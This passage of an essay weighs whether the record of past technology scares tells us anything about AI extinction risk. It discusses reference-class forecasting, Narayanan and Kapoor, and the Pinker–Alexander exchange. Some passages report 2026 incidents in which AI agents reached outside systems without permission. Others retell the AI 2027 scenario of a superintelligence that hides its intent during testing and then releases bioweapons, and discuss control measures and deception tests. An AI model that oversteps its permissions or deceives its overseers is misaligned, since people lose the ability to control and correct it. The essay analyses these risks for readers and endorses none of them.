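Hanson has a much better claim to be taking the outside view than the columnists do, because he gave a reason for choosing his reference class and calculated a number. His number is far more dramatic than anything in the columns, so taking the outside view doesn't always lead to a calm forecast. But he relies on only two accelerations, which is a tiny sample. Yudkowsky's position has the opposite weakness, because anyone who rejects every class on the grounds that the new case is unique loses the main protection against a detailed story that merely sounds convincing.

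Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, recommended that people stop using the term “outside view.” Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 project, had once urged others to take the outside view more often, but then noticed them using the term for at least seven methods besides forecasting from a reference class. These included extending a trend, deferring to experts, and feeling that an idea was too weird to be true. He guessed that only about a fifth of the uses involved a reference class. Studies of forecasting support the use of reference classes, and he objected that people were giving the other methods the same credibility.

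Yudkowsky prompted him to add that people also call mere analogies "reference class forecasting". A proper reference class needs more cases, and they must closely resemble the new one. By this standard, a list that runs from the gramophone to television is a set of analogies.

A critical reviewer of the post thought Kokotajlo had gone too far. The reviewer had found the broad distinction between looking at patterns and looking at mechanisms useful, and thought people only needed to specify which method they meant. Kokotajlo found this sensible but stood by his stronger advice. Either rule would improve the columns. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, told Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* that extinction by AI was a "made-up risk" that came mainly from science fiction, and put it on a par with aliens landing tomorrow. There is no record of alien landings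 from which to calculate a rate, so Kaplan is using what Kokotajlo calls the anti-weirdness heuristic. This is a reasonable way to decide which strange claims to ignore when time is short, but it doesn't provide a probability.

In 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that no suitable reference class exists for extinction by AI. In their view, nobody can use past animal extinctions or industrial upheavals to estimate how likely people are to build a superintelligence or lose control of it. They concluded that forecasts of the risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Both are sceptical of AI doom, and columnists can fairly quote them against Hubinger's 10 per cent estimate.

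But if no reference class is suitable for AI, neither is the class of past technology panics, so we can't infer anything about AI from its base rate. A columnist who rejects Hubinger's number because AI is unlike anything before it can't consistently dismiss his warning for being like all the others.

Some steps in the argument for AI risk can be compared with past cases, even if the whole argument cannot. Researchers could count how often software that passed its tests failed in use, or how often companies released products that their own staff had called unsafe. These rates would help in judging whether companies are likely to make serious mistakes and fail to catch them, though they would not give a probability of extinction.

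### Four claimed differences

Writers concerned about AI risk usually answer lists of past scares by naming ways AI differs from earlier technologies. Four of these differences affect whether the record of past scares applies to AI.

One difference is that AI systems can act on their own. A live wire is dangerous only to people who come into contact with it, whereas an AI agent works towards a goal over many steps and chooses those steps itself. This is a difference of degree, because people have already used machines that act without further instructions. In August 2012, faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital lost about 440 million dollars in roughly 45 minutes. But that program could only buy and sell shares, while an agent with access to a computer can do much of what a person at the keyboard can.

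In 2026, AI agents from several companies reached outside systems without permission. In the July case, which Singal describes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, OpenAI did not notice until Hugging Face told it. These incidents are good evidence that agents can take harmful steps nobody asked for and that a leading company can miss them, but they don't show that the agents wanted power or could have resisted being switched off.

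The strongest objection is that people caused the failures. Michael Hiltzik of the Los Angeles Times points out that OpenAI deliberately disabled safeguards for its test. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who has followed the field for more than 40 years, thinks "rogue" agents escaping their cages is a misleading metaphor, and blames the people who failed to make the tests safe. They may well be right about the blame, but negligence can still cause harm, and the people at risk want to know how many other developers ignore signs of danger.

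Hiltzik's objection matters more if ordinary precautions would have prevented the incidents. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and argue for such precautions. They want companies to limit a system's permissions, monitor it, audit it and build in automatic cut-outs, so that safety doesn't depend on the system's good intentions. These measures would probably have stopped much of what happened in 2026. Whether they would work against a system better than its overseers at finding weaknesses is an open question that experience with electricity can't answer.

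Another claimed difference is that some of the people building AI are themselves raising the alarm. An essayist at Prospect complains that readers assume the builders must know best, and quotes the linguist Emily Bender on "how expertise is being constructed" in the news. In the essayist's view, industry insiders are believed whether they promise paradise or ruin, while outside critics are dismissed as sceptics. The complaint is fair, but LeCun, as eminent a builder as Hinton and Bengio, doesn't share their fears, so anyone who trusts builders because they are builders gets contradictory advice. Their disagreement also makes it hard to use expert opinion to defend the view that the risk is practically zero or that disaster is practically certain.

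Risk-concerned writers also claim that AI develops faster than institutions can adapt. Von Neumann gave the most thoughtful version of the "we are still here" argument, writing that humanity had faced similar tests and "seems to have a congenital ability to come through, after varying amounts of trouble". Nielsen, a scientist who wrote a book on neural networks, agrees that people have done surprisingly well, and says he would leave such worries to later generations if superintelligence were not on the horizon. He fears that it would speed up all of science and technology, so that new dangers appeared faster than people could deal with them. Cities had years to bury their electric wires, and they might have had much more trouble if ten equally dangerous inventions had arrived in the same decade.

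Narayanan and Kapoor reply that critics confuse the speed of invention with the speed of use. Factories needed about forty years to benefit much from electric power, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Nielsen accepts part of this, granting that scientists have to observe the world, sometimes over long periods, and that removing one bottleneck will reveal others.

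The slow spread of AI through hospitals and factories would give regulators time to deal with harms there. It offers less protection against a danger that starts inside an AI company, because the company can set a new model to work on designing the next one within days, without any customers. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence therefore supports treating AI in the wider economy like earlier technologies, but AI companies may be an exception.

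The most important difference between AI and earlier technologies, if it is real, is that people might not survive AI's first serious failure. Engineers improved wiring and reactors by learning from accidents. In the AI 2027 scenario, which Pinker retells with some relish, people get no such chance. A superintelligent AI bides its time until its makers believe it is safe, then provides cures for most diseases and ends poverty. In mid-2030, because it sees people as an impediment, it releases a dozen biological weapons at once.

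Narayanan and Kapoor object that companies don't hand important decisions to an untried system. A machine that took orders as literally as Bostrom's would fail at an errand like buying a box of paper clips, long before anyone gave it a factory. That is a good answer to worries about a clumsy machine, but the AI in the scenario behaves well because it understands that people are testing it, so a trial period would not expose it.

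But a theory of this kind is easy to protect from evidence, because its supporters can treat misbehaviour as a warning and say that a well-behaved AI may be biding its time. Good behaviour is almost as probable on this theory as on the theory that AI is safe, so years of it would hardly change anyone's opinion. Writers who worry about AI risk need a test that a deceptive system would fail, such as a check for signs of deception in a model's internal workings. Until a reliable test exists, they can reasonably say that good behaviour proves little, but they can't count it as evidence for their view.

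### Untestable assumptions

RAND's Michael Vermeer raises this objection to all forecasts of extinction. The Los Angeles Times quotes his recent remarks that these predictions usually appear as numerical forecasts by qualified experts but are "better understood as prophecies", and that each depends on "critical untestable assumptions" about how events would lead to extinction.

Nielsen gives three reasons why it is hard to make a detailed case that AI could cause extinction. Any route to extinction that people can describe today doesn't take a superhuman intelligence to discover. A really convincing argument would lead people to prevent the disaster. The most convincing argument would be a workable recipe for mass death, which responsible people hesitate to write down or share.

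The second and third reasons apply to many dangers, including terrorism, and governments still assess those by showing the evidence to a few people in private. The first is more specific to AI. But explaining why evidence is missing does not replace the evidence, and Nielsen himself says it is reasonable to demand a detailed argument. He notes that when Szilard and Einstein alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb, they had detailed claims about which materials would split and how a runaway reaction would follow.

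Vermeer's standard also applies to reassuring forecasts. A columnist who predicts that people will keep control of any future AI also can't test their assumptions about machines that do not exist yet. Vermeer's argument is a good reason to distrust precise figures, whether 10 per cent or 0.38 per cent, but not a reason to treat the risk as zero.

### Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker has used the record of past scares against fears of AI for longer than most columnists. In the "Existential Threats" chapter of his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he traces warnings of doom back to the Hebrew prophets and the Book of Revelation, then uses the Year 2000 bug to show that scientists are no better. He was in New Zealand at midnight and phoned his family to tell them that nothing had happened. He concludes that the threat was barely more serious than the message on a street preacher's sandwich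 board, and he compares the programmers who took credit for averting it to a salesman who cites the absence of elephants as proof that his elephant repellent works.

Torres, the historian of ideas about human extinction, answered the chapter almost line by line in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”*. Pinker's source for the bug was a short New York Times article with a documentary video. Torres found that the article called much of the alarm overblown, but also described "legitimate concerns" and credited the repairs with helping financial markets reopen quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Pinker left out both of those points. He also gave the worldwide cost as 100 billion dollars, which is roughly what the Senate committee estimated for the United States alone. He had better support for his point that many countries and small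 businesses prepared little and had few problems, as Quiggin had argued.

Torres also objects that Pinker moves back and forth between religious prophecy and scientific warnings, which have entirely different foundations. The objection is strong for climate change and nuclear war, where scientists have measurements. Torres puts misaligned superintelligence on the same list, but nobody can measure that yet, so warnings about it fall somewhere between prophecy and science.

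Pinker wrote that a probability given for a rare disaster is "essentially a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence". Torres responded with an informal Oxford survey in which the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19 per cent. But a survey of subjective estimates doesn't answer Pinker's complaint, and people who choose to study extinction are likely to think it more probable than others do. Freitas-Groff (2018), in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, replied more simply that many mistaken predictions in the past "can't lead us to write off all such worries". He thought that even a small risk from AI justified spending a modest amount on it.

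The introduction to Pinker's essay in *Possible Minds* lists ten fears, and he or his editor chose these comparisons loosely. Pandora, Faust, the Sorcerer's Apprentice, Frankenstein and HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, are characters in stories. Overpopulation, the exhaustion of resources, stolen suitcase nuclear bombs, the Year 2000 bug and grey goo are things people actually warned about. A story cannot be a false alarm, so half of the list should not count as failed predictions.

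By 2023 Pinker was relying more on the argument that discussions of extinction by AI pile one dubious assumption on another. This was his main complaint in an email exchange that Hanania published in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, though he also called the discussions "unmoored" from the history of technology, among other subjects. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* quotes the passage, and Cowen adds that his own view is not far from it. Like Cowen's complaint about nine-part arguments, Pinker's is a reason to distrust long chains of reasoning, regardless of how many past scares came to nothing.

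In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined in an open letter in the online magazine Quillette, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese report on the letter, he argued that the paper clip story confuses intelligence with a drive to dominate. He also admitted underestimating how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them, and found it ironic that many people driving that race came from the circles that had warned about the risks. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight.

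Alexander's reply, also an open letter, uses the argument from failed predictions against Pinker. Pinker, he writes, doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would get much more intelligent than it already was. In 2022 they disagreed about whether later models would still fail at sums like adding one trophy to two, and GPT-4 did them easily. This record is a fairer test than a list of old scares, because it covers one person's forecasts about one subject and the results are known. But those forecasts were only about what AI can do, and being wrong about that doesn't make Pinker wrong to doubt that a capable AI would turn on people.

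Pinker and Alexander also disagree about whether intelligence is a single quantity, which affects whether AI belongs in the class of encounters between more and less capable groups. Pinker holds that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. If so, it may make little sense to call an AI "more capable" than humanity overall. Alexander answers with a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' test scores. He also cites a 2017 spoof paper, which argued that no machine could ever be larger than a human because size has many dimensions. That reasoning fails for size, since a cruise ship is larger than a person.

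The spoof answers the claim that intelligence is too vague a word to use, and answers it well. But it doesn't refute Pinker's point about experiments, since even a brilliant machine would have to wait for a cell culture to grow. Alexander accepts that progress will eventually level off, and says nobody has a compelling argument for where. That is true, but it also means nobody has a compelling argument that progress will level off far above human ability.

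Pinker continued the exchange on 23 November in a long Quillette essay. He opens with the deaths in AI 2027, which Alexander helped to write, and notes that the scenario's most likely year was then about six weeks away, but acknowledges that the forecasters' median dates were later. Unlike Ehrlich's famines or the Year 2000 bug, this is a forecast about AI itself, and readers will soon be able to check parts of it. The essay's subtitle lists its themes as intelligence, consciousness, altruism, rationality and the difference between AI safety and AI doom. The record of past scares is not among them, or among the reasons that IT之家 reports from his September letter. Pinker's clearest support for columnists' lists of past scares is in what he wrote before ChatGPT.
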